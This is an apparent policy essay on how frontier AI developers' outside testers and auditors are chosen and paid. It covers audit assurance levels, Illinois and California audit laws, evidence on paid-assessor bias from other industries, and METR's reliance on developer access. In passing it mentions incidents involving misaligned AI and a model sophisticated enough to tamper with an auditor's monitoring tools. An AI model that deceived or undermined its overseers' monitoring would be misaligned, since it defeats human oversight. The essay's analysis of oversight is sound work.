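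Defenders of testing also argue that laws are easier to pass when people who can carry them out already exist. If testers have working methods, a law only has to make developers use them. Otherwise, legislators would have to set up an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details later, which takes more political will. Leicht adds, less flatteringly, that evaluations are popular in policy partly because they place fairly little burden on industry. A critic could reasonably fear that legislators will pass a testing requirement for that reason and then feel that they have dealt with the problem.

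Political conditions have changed since that discussion. By November 2026, Johnson was reporting that a voter backlash against AI had helped to define the midterm elections, and that the Democratic leader in the House had called AI regulation a top priority for his party's new majority. Barnes had listed several ways METR might do some good, including helping to turn more political will to act, if it ever came, into a better-informed response, and making it more likely that the public hears about incidents involving misaligned AI and that someone analyses them well. METR has since studied the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research and begun to investigate Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide. The critics could answer that the incidents themselves changed the politics, and that a larger campaign for binding rules would have been better prepared to use them.

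## The case for changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Some people who want stricter checks on developers still think private testers should carry out most of them, but object to the developer picking the tester, setting the terms and paying. Brundage and colleagues make this case most fully. They want private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed to check frontier developers well. But they warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up "rubber stamping", as they say financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis.

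Some of the paper's coauthors work for organisations that could win business if audits became normal, including Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. But the proposals would also restrict what such organisations could earn and from whom, so they don't only serve those organisations' commercial interests.

### How much an audit can establish

An audit might involve three weeks of testing a chatbot or several years of free access to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state which of four *AI assurance levels* the audit reached, so readers know how much the auditor accepted without checking.

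| Level | What the auditor can do | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Test one system for a few weeks or months, and read some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Spend months reading internal records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
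| 3 (high) | Watch the company for several years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Check continuously, with hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough guesses. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They suggest level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 1, an auditor might report that it looked for three weeks and found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could confirm that the company had followed its own rules when it decided to release the model. Nobody can yet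 carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Level 4 is meant for situations as serious as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

The rules on independence also get stricter at each level. A level 1 auditor only has to make the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures. A level 2 auditor must also earn income from a range of clients and disclose its terms of engagement. The money doesn't have to come from someone other than the audited company until level 3. A developer could therefore meet both of the paper's near-term recommendations and still pay its auditor. Yet Brundage and colleagues say it would be better to move away from such payments before the industry grows much larger, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

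Waiting to change who pays the auditor makes some sense, because a level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, and a dishonest company could fool it no matter who paid. But an auditor with little evidence has to use more judgement, for example about whether an odd result deserves another week of work. These decisions give the auditor plenty of room to be lenient, which is a reason to change the payer well before level 3.

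### Limiting the influence of a developer that pays

An auditor that gets most of its income from one developer risks losing that income if it offends the developer. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm with clients of equal size would need at least seven to stay within a 15% limit and ten to stay within a 10% limit. There are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other sources of income. A large accounting firm could meet the limit easily but would need to hire or subcontract people who understand AI.

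They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and keep auditing separate from consulting. Under that rule, a tester that advised a developer on its safeguards could not also audit those safeguards.

Disclosure doesn't stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose one tester insists on reading internal risk reports and publishing its conclusions, while another will accept two weeks of access to a chatbot and let the developer veto publication. A developer with something to hide will choose the less demanding tester. Standard terms would guarantee every auditor the same minimum access, independence and right to report. The developer could still correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it.

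Even under identical contracts, some auditors will be more worried than others by the same evidence, and a developer can find out which ones worry least. Standard contract terms can't stop the developer from hiring one of those as long as the developer chooses the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend *cooling-off periods*, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. Otherwise an auditor might go easy on a future employer, or review decisions they helped make at the developer a few months earlier. But many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Many also hold shares in those companies, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical part of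 an audit but not lead it, and that no lead auditor could directly own shares in the developer. A strict waiting period would probably affect METR, which employs former staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The most ambitious proposal is a body that inspects the auditors. American finance has one, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards needed final government approval. It could examine the quality of audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. At present, a lenient auditor runs little risk, because hardly anyone except the developer sees its detailed work. An inspector who could review that work would give the auditor a reason not to be lenient. But the inspectors would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors and could have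 the same conflicts of interest.

### Who else could pay

All these safeguards could work even if the developer kept paying the auditor. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, large customers, or some mixture. They don't analyse each option in detail, but for each we can ask who would choose the auditor and who would gain from a lenient report.

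An insurer could send in an auditor of its choice before deciding what to charge a developer for liability cover. A lenient report would cost the insurer money, because the insurer would charge too little. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention for this reason. However, an insurer only cares about losses up to the limit of its policy. With a $100 million limit, it would lose no more from an accident that did $10 billion of damage than from one that did $100 million. Insurers might also compete for a rich client by asking for easy audits, or decline to cover AI at all. An audit that an insurer ordered for its own pricing might never become public.

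With a regulator's pool, developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose the auditors and pay them from it. The officials choosing an auditor would not profit from a lenient report, but they could still prefer one, perhaps because their government wanted to promote its own AI companies or because they had already allowed the model onto the market. A government hostile to a company could look for a harsh auditor. Drawing auditors at random from an approved list would make both kinds of interference harder. A regulator used to running tenders over many months would also struggle to appoint an auditor in the weeks before a release.

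An industry levy would take a small share of every developer's revenue. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $500,000, about the cost of a level 1 audit. Either an industry body or an independent organisation could run the fund and choose the auditors. An industry body might have a reason to prefer lenient auditors, because a frightening report about one developer might bring regulation on the rest. A fund that starts out independent may not stay that way. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for research projects, began under an outside manager but passed to the developers' own industry body when that manager closed.

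Large customers, such as banks and hospital groups, could choose and pay for an auditor before they bought a model. A lenient report would normally hurt them by putting their own accounts or patients at risk. But once a hospital has built its systems around a model, the managers who chose it may prefer a report that justifies their decision. Customers also have little reason to investigate dangers to other people, such as the model helping a terrorist, or to examine models that the developer uses only internally. And each customer would rather have another customer pay. Brundage and colleagues separately recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would commit at least one kind of very large customer to auditing.

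A mixed system might use a levy to pay for a basic audit every year and have insurers pay for deeper ones. It would be harder to influence two auditors paid from different sources, and a disagreement between them would alert outsiders. But a mixed system could change very little if the developer still picked the auditor paid by the levy, because the auditor would still need to please the developer to get the work.

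Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these arrangements yet. They say there is little evidence on how well the arrangements work and that the best model for frontier AI is still unclear. In the best-known experiment, researchers changed how pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, were assigned and paid, but that industry is very different from AI.

Changing who chooses the auditor may matter more than changing who pays. If a developer paid a fixed fee and a regulator assigned the auditor, leniency wouldn't help the auditor win the next contract, although the auditor would still need the developer to cooperate on access. Developers can reasonably object that an auditor may see model weights and unreleased plans, and may also work for their competitors. They could have a right to reject an auditor on security grounds, if someone outside the company reviewed each rejection.

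### Illinois requires audits from 2028

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after California and New York had passed frontier AI laws that do not require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit rules.

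The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. A version from before the signing defines these developers by revenue above $500 million and by the computing power used in training. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest of these companies no more than 0.2% of its revenue.

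The bill prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's results, but it doesn't define "independent". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act has both rules. The developer picks the auditor, and the bill expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor. The audit provisions don't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer or require a cooling-off period for the auditor's staff.

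Banning payment by results won't remove an auditor's incentive to keep a client. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five years. Its fee for the first year's audit is safe whatever it finds, but a harsh report could cost it the remaining $4 million. Brundage and colleagues also say that such a ban isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings.

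The Illinois act limits what a developer can do with a bad report. According to the bill's text, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information but must describe and justify what it removes. OpenAI's sample contracts, by contrast, generally let testers publish only with the company's approval. The Illinois report must also disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring a signature improves results.

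The scope of the audit is a bigger weakness. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act lists topics the plan must cover, but the developer decides how demanding the plan is. Even an independent auditor could correctly find that a company had complied with a weak plan.

Developers also had some influence on the rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. It doesn't say who asked for which change, and both safety advocates and developers could want auditors to be well qualified. The station reported a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation.

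### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

Two California laws from September 2026 focus on the auditors. The first creates a category of approved assessor, the *independent verification organisation*, and requires a state agency to develop approval criteria by 2028. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary, and under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation.

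A verification organisation may take "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. The market-rate limit should rule out inflated fees that work as bribes, but a market rate will be hard to establish while nearly all fees in the field are secret. When the agency sets its criteria, it must consider whether the organisation is free of the company's control and has no "operational or management dependence" on it. That phrase leaves out financial dependence, but under a separate criterion, financial relationships must not affect an organisation's judgement, so the agency could still limit income from one client.

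Earlier versions of the bill would have made certification much more valuable to developers in lawsuits over harm. It was initially a defence to liability, and in a later draft it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. Developers therefore gain less from a lenient auditor, but they also have less reason to pay for an audit at all.

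The second law covers audits of the controls a company needs in order to comply with California law. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct them. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains a much fuller account of independence than the Illinois bill does:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one.
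- It can't audit a system or control that it designed or operated for the client.
- It can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

The law's ban on auditing one's own work could affect Apollo Research. If Apollo set up and ran its Watcher software for a developer, it probably couldn't then audit that developer's monitoring of AI agents. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version seems to let them accept an offer the day after the work ends. Brundage and colleagues wanted cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditor and client, but California requires them in only one.

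The register is also a limited version of the proposed auditor of auditors, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules, but the law doesn't set up routine inspections of their work. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

### Voluntary codes

The European Union's code of practice makes its signatories responsible for having qualified outsiders evaluate their models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from the code that calls these outsiders "independent" but does not specify who pays them, and the developer presumably finds its own evaluator. Companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act, which gives them some legal incentive to join. But Brundage and colleagues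 note that the requirement depends on whether signatories can find qualified evaluators. A developer could therefore benefit if they stayed scarce.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and its promise of outside auditors or evaluators doesn't by itself stop developers from choosing and paying them.

Testers have written their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Brundage and colleagues, it bans payment that depends on results, gives testers freedom over their methods, and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. The disclosure rule presumably means that a developer can be a tester's main source of income. METR, a founding member of the Forum, refuses developers' fees, but a rule against fees would have excluded many of the testers the standard is meant to cover.

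## Does being paid by the company under test change the findings?

METR refuses fees from developers and Apollo Research charges them, so they partly disagree about whether testers write more favorable reports about companies that pay them. Companies in other industries have paid their own inspectors for decades, and researchers have measured the effects in several of those industries.

### When a lenient report would pay

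In an invented example, a tester earns $5 million a year, including $500,000 (10%) from one developer. It hopes to keep all of its funding for four more years, so the developer's share is worth $2 million. The tester has found something alarming in the developer's model and thinks a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the developer's funding by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of a harsh report is therefore 30% of $2 million, or $600,000.

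A lenient report is risky too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone discovers the leniency, and that the tester then loses all its other clients and donors, who would have provided $18 million over the four years. The expected cost is $1.8 million, so even a tester that cared only about money would write the harsh report.

The answer changes if the developer provides more of the tester's income:

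| Developer's share of the tester's income | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 million | $1.8 million |
| 25% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 50% | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 80% | $4.8 million | $0.4 million |

As a client's share of a tester's income grows, the tester has more to lose by being harsh and less other income to lose by being lenient. If *q* is the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report and *d* is the chance that someone discovers leniency, a lenient report earns the tester more on average once the client's share of income exceeds *d*/(*d* + *q*). With the numbers above, that threshold is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

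If the chance of discovery were only 2%, the threshold would drop to about 6%, so a tester could comply with the 10% or 15% income limits used in other industries and still gain from being lenient. Those limits work much better if somebody occasionally re-checks the tester's work.

Many testers would report a danger even if it cost them money, so we can't use the example to predict what any of them will do. It also leaves out bias that the tester doesn't notice. To learn how people respond to this pressure, we need to look at industries where researchers could check inspectors' reports against other evidence.

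### Pollution auditors who almost never found a violation

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting factories to get a yearly audit from a private firm. The factory picks and pays the firm. The rules already included safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

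Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Among plants under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' readings put 59% over it. Suspiciously, about 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

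Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The engineers found violations in about 44% of readings, so the auditors were hiding roughly two-thirds of them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the typical cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

For about half of the plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also had engineers re-check a random 20% of readings. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

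False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining. The plants also cut their pollution, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear the regulator.

We can't tell how much of this came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would have had little effect alone. If a central fund had paid but plants had still chosen their auditors, the plants could have kept looking for lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but left the price at 24,000 rupees, the auditors still couldn't have afforded to do the work.

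The experiment offers some evidence about the effects of the new system's separate parts. When the bonus for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. But auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before any bonus, so the bonus can't explain the whole difference.

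Other evidence is more relevant to AI. Firms whose work the engineers had recently re-checked became more accurate, even at plants that still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative, and it didn't come from random assignment. If it's right, re-checking can reduce bias even when the company under assessment keeps paying. A developer that insists on choosing its tester might still accept having the tester's work re-checked.

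Many of the auditors in the experiment became much more accurate once they had a financial incentive to be, so their bias was at least partly a response to incentives. This is some evidence against the argument that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. But the bias didn't disappear under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

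### Smaller effects among rating agencies and factory inspectors

Gujarat's auditors were small firms with little public reputation, in a market that the regulator considered unreliable. Credit rating agencies are more like well-known AI testers in this respect. The agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors use the grades only if they trust the agency.

Moody's switched from charging investors for ratings to charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

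The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This rise lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That makes an unrelated change at S&P in 1974 a less likely explanation, since it would probably have affected other bonds too.

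A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, because S&P might have been too strict before. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default any less often. This is some evidence against an innocent explanation of generous ratings. Investors also seemed to notice, because they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds.

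*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a paper from the think tank Progressive Policy Institute, defends having bond issuers pay for their own ratings, concluding that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It finds that bonds with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis. But an agency can rank bonds correctly and still rate all of them too generously. Similarly, a tester could correctly identify the most dangerous of five AI models but wrongly judge all five safe enough to release.

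Investors can also want generous ratings, because a good rating may let them hold higher-yield bonds without setting aside as much capital. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. So we can't assume that investor-paid ratings are accurate and attribute any difference from issuer-paid ratings to the issuer's fee.

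Who pays also seems to have a fairly small effect on the findings of inspections of working conditions in factories. Clothing, toy and electronics brands commission these inspections to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay staff. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Inspectors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 per inspection instead of 6.5.

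The study compared inspections of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the result. But nobody assigned the payer at random. Short and colleagues included payment as a control while studying other influences on inspectors. They learned from interviews that the brand usually decided who paid and that the decision didn't depend on the factory's record of violations. This evidence makes the comparison more credible, but conditions at a factory could still have changed between inspections.

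The 8% effect of factory payment is similar in size to the effect of choosing different inspectors. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before found 4% fewer violations, and mixed teams of men and women found 7% more than all-male teams. Each extra training course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with about 0.14 more violations found, so four courses would roughly offset the effect of the factory paying. A tester that refuses fees could still lose some accuracy if it keeps sending the same people back to the same developer.

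### Drug trials and what people conclude from them

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

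Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Sponsored studies didn't do worse on the usual checks of method, such as how researchers divided patients into groups, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Cochrane concludes that there is a bias these checks don't detect. For instance, a company might run a trial that is well conducted but unhelpful because it compares the company's drug with a weak alternative. There may also be an innocent explanation, which is that companies pay for large trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect a drug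 to work.

But that explanation doesn't account for another of Cochrane's findings. The written conclusions of sponsored studies were about 17% less likely to agree with the studies' results than those of other studies. A company that picked only good drugs would get good results, but the conclusions should still match them. The estimate is based on only six papers and has an uncertainty range of about 2% to 30%, so the gap could be small.

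Money from several sources might reduce the bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 trials that had at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. This is consistent with donors making a paid tester more independent, but it's weak evidence, because successful trials probably attract more citations and companies may share the cost of trials they feel less sure about.

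### How much carries over to AI testing

All of these studies suggest that assessors are more lenient with whoever pays them, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Auditors in Gujarat hid about two-thirds of violations under the old system, while factory inspectors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory paid. The studies measure different things, so we can't place AI testers on a scale between them. But we can ask which features of AI testing would make the problem better or worse.

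AI testing has few agreed standards, so a tester can usually be lenient without writing anything false, whereas an auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number to pass a dirty plant. The tester can stop looking after two weeks, treat a strange result as a fluke, or describe a risk as "moderate" when a colleague would have written "serious". I therefore expect bias to show up mostly in what testers choose to investigate and how they summarise it. The drug trials suggest that high technical standards won't necessarily prevent this.

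Outsiders also rarely re-check the work, because they can't get the unreleased model. This lowers the chance of discovery, which mattered so much in the illustration. After release, anyone can look for problems that a tester missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5, but this is only a partial substitute. The public still can't see how an early version behaved, or what a tester read in the model's private reasoning and left out of its report.

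There are few frontier developers, so a commercial tester could easily get a quarter or half of its income from one of them. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from credit ratings that the size of the client matters. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings of an agency that issuers pay with those of one that investors pay, and the difference was larger when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

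Well-known testers have more to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat. If METR or Apollo Research hid a serious danger and people found out, it could lose donors, staff and the trust of governments. Concern for their reputation probably explains part of why factory inspectors and rating agencies did so much better than Gujarat's auditors. But S&P was well known and still raised its ratings when issuers began to pay. Duflo and colleagues also warn that in the United States, even markets with only a few large assessors haven't produced reliable reports without oversight from regulators.

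Donors help counter the company's influence if they provide a large share of a tester's income and would stop giving over a lenient report. But they need to see the evidence to tell whether a report is lenient. A foundation that reads only the published summary is no more able than the public to notice that the tester softened it.

Developers may also have less reason to punish AI testers than Gujarat's plants had to punish auditors. Gujarat's regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. An AI developer can usually release its model despite a harsh report. This could change as audits gain legal force, which they will in Illinois from 2028. Testers who behave well under voluntary arrangements may not behave as well when a bad report can lead to a fine.

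I suspect that fees from developers push testers' judgements somewhat in the client's favour, and that established testers rarely fabricate findings. Even a small bias could matter, because developers often choose safeguards based on whether a model has crossed some threshold of danger. For a model near the threshold, a slightly milder judgement could mean weaker safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and FrontierMath

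There is little direct evidence from AI testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Two cases mainly illustrate how much we would need to know about a tester's payments before drawing any conclusion.

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of the model. This is about as harsh as a tester's advice can be. But Apollo Research didn't name the developers that paid it in its 2024 update, so we can't count the advice as an example of a paid tester giving its client bad news.

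If Anthropic did pay, the case shows that a paid tester can still give unwelcome advice. It would still be a fairly easy test of independence, because the advice was about an early version that Anthropic could change before release. A developer can publish such a warning and say that it has since improved the model. Advice against releasing the finished model would do the developer far more harm, and a tester might hesitate longer before giving it. We know about this advice only because Anthropic chose to publish it, so we can't tell how rare such advice is.

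OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, but Epoch AI disclosed this late. Until it did, people could read a model's score without knowing that one of the companies competing on the test had helped pay for it.

A developer wants its model to look weak on a safety test of dangerous abilities but strong on a test of mathematics. So if OpenAI's money had influenced FrontierMath, we would expect it to make OpenAI's models look better at mathematics than they were. The late disclosure doesn't show that this happened, but it does show that a respected nonprofit can fail to tell readers about a conflict of interest in time for them to take it into account.

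Epoch AI now says it will disclose any industry sponsorship of its research and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. Its public client list shows two further projects for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data, and work for Google DeepMind that year testing an AI mathematician on the same benchmark. Readers can now at least see that OpenAI has helped pay for a test used to measure Google DeepMind's system.

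### A comparison that could settle it

METR and Apollo Research mostly test for different things, so their reports would differ even if the same foundation paid for both. We therefore can't learn much about the effect of fees by comparing how harsh their reports are.

A fair comparison would have two similarly skilled teams test the same unreleased model for the same danger, with the same access, time and budget. The developer would pay one team, chosen by coin toss, and could hire it again. An independent fund would pay the other. Both teams would give their conclusions to a third party before the developer saw them. Reviewers who didn't know who had paid each team would then check the conclusions against the raw results.

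Detecting a small effect would take many tests. In Gujarat, the new system cut false reports of compliance from about 29% of readings to about 6%. If fees made that much difference to AI testing, about 40 reports from each group would usually be enough to show it. If the effect were as small as the one in factory inspections, 5.9 problems per report instead of 6.5, detecting it would take about 270 reports from each group, even if the counts varied only by chance. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found only about 166 outside evaluations in 75 system cards. Having both teams test the same model would remove some of the noise, but a small effect could still take years to detect.

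The experiment should also separate the effect of paying testers from the effect of choosing them, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't do. In some tests, the developer would pay a team someone else picked. In others, the developer would pick the team and an independent fund would pay. If reports were milder only when the developer picked the team, testers could keep charging developers as long as someone else assigned the work.

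A cheaper version could reuse transcripts from old tests. Researchers could give the same transcripts to two groups of analysts and tell one group that the developer was paying them and might hire them again. This would not measure bias in what testers choose to investigate, but it would show whether a fee changes how analysts interpret the same evidence.

As a first step that needs no experiment, developers and testers could also publish their fees. Researchers could then check whether a tester's reports get milder as a client's share of its income grows. S&P gave more generous credit ratings where it probably earned larger fees, and a similar pattern among AI testers would be strong evidence that payment affects their findings.

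## Does dependence on access bias a tester too?

METR can turn down a developer's money and pay its staff from donations, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. If a developer can respond to an unwelcome report by denying the tester access next time, refusing fees removes only some of the pressure on the tester.

Brundage and colleagues explain how dependence on access could bias a tester. Developers take part in testing by choice, and a tester sees the next model only if the developer still wants to cooperate. The tester may therefore avoid findings or disclosures that could end its access, even if nobody asks it to. Press coverage can make this worse, because a developer that gets bad headlines for admitting a safety problem has a reason to hide the next one, and its testers have a reason to describe it more gently. Auditors in other industries feel similar pressure,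 but mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators give them some protection.

### Why access is harder to replace than a fee

Lost access is harder to replace than lost funding, because a tester can look for another client or a donor but can't get OpenAI's unreleased models from another company.

METR's record shows how much it relies on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR worked with the developer on every listed report about an OpenAI or Anthropic model. It could test those models without permission after release, but by then the developer would already have made the decision the test was supposed to inform.

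In the earlier example about fees, the invented odds made leniency more profitable once one developer supplied more than 25% of a tester's income. The same odds give a rough idea of the incentive that access creates. Suppose a purely self-interested tester charges nothing, and donors support it for what it learns inside four equally important developers. Each developer is then responsible for 25% of the tester's support, which is exactly the threshold. If a fifth developer let the tester in, each one's share would fall to 20% and the tester would do better by being honest. If one of the four shut the tester out, each remaining share would rise to 33% and the tester would do better by being lenient. Real testers have better motives, but they do work in an industry with very few developers.

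The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to let outside evaluators in, so expelling a tester after a harsh report would look like retaliation. But a developer can instead give the tester fewer days, share fewer documents or agree to a narrower question, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution.

### What METR gave up in the Frontier Risk Report

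METR has been unusually open about how this pressure affected its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which of their non-public information it could disclose.

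The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The companies got a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and it lists several concessions.

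The largest was a company's right to withdraw silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether a fifth started. Suppose six companies join a study and two have a serious problem. If one of those two leaves quietly, the public sees a problem at one company in five (20%), when the true figure is two in six (33%). The tester knows about the company that left but has agreed not to mention it.

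Without this option, a nervous company might never have joined, and METR would have learned nothing about it. That is a reasonable defence for a first attempt. The defence is weaker if the exercise is repeated, because a company that has already taken part would be noticed if it dropped out, and could reasonably be asked to commit in advance.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed from the report without a note.

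METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This presumably made it easier to get four competitors to join one study, and a comparison could have been unfair if some had shared more than others. But customers and regulators can't favour the safer company without comparing them, so the omission most helped whichever company had the weakest precautions.

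METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. It says this affected the design of the pilot, such as the silent exit, and smaller judgement calls, such as its relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction.

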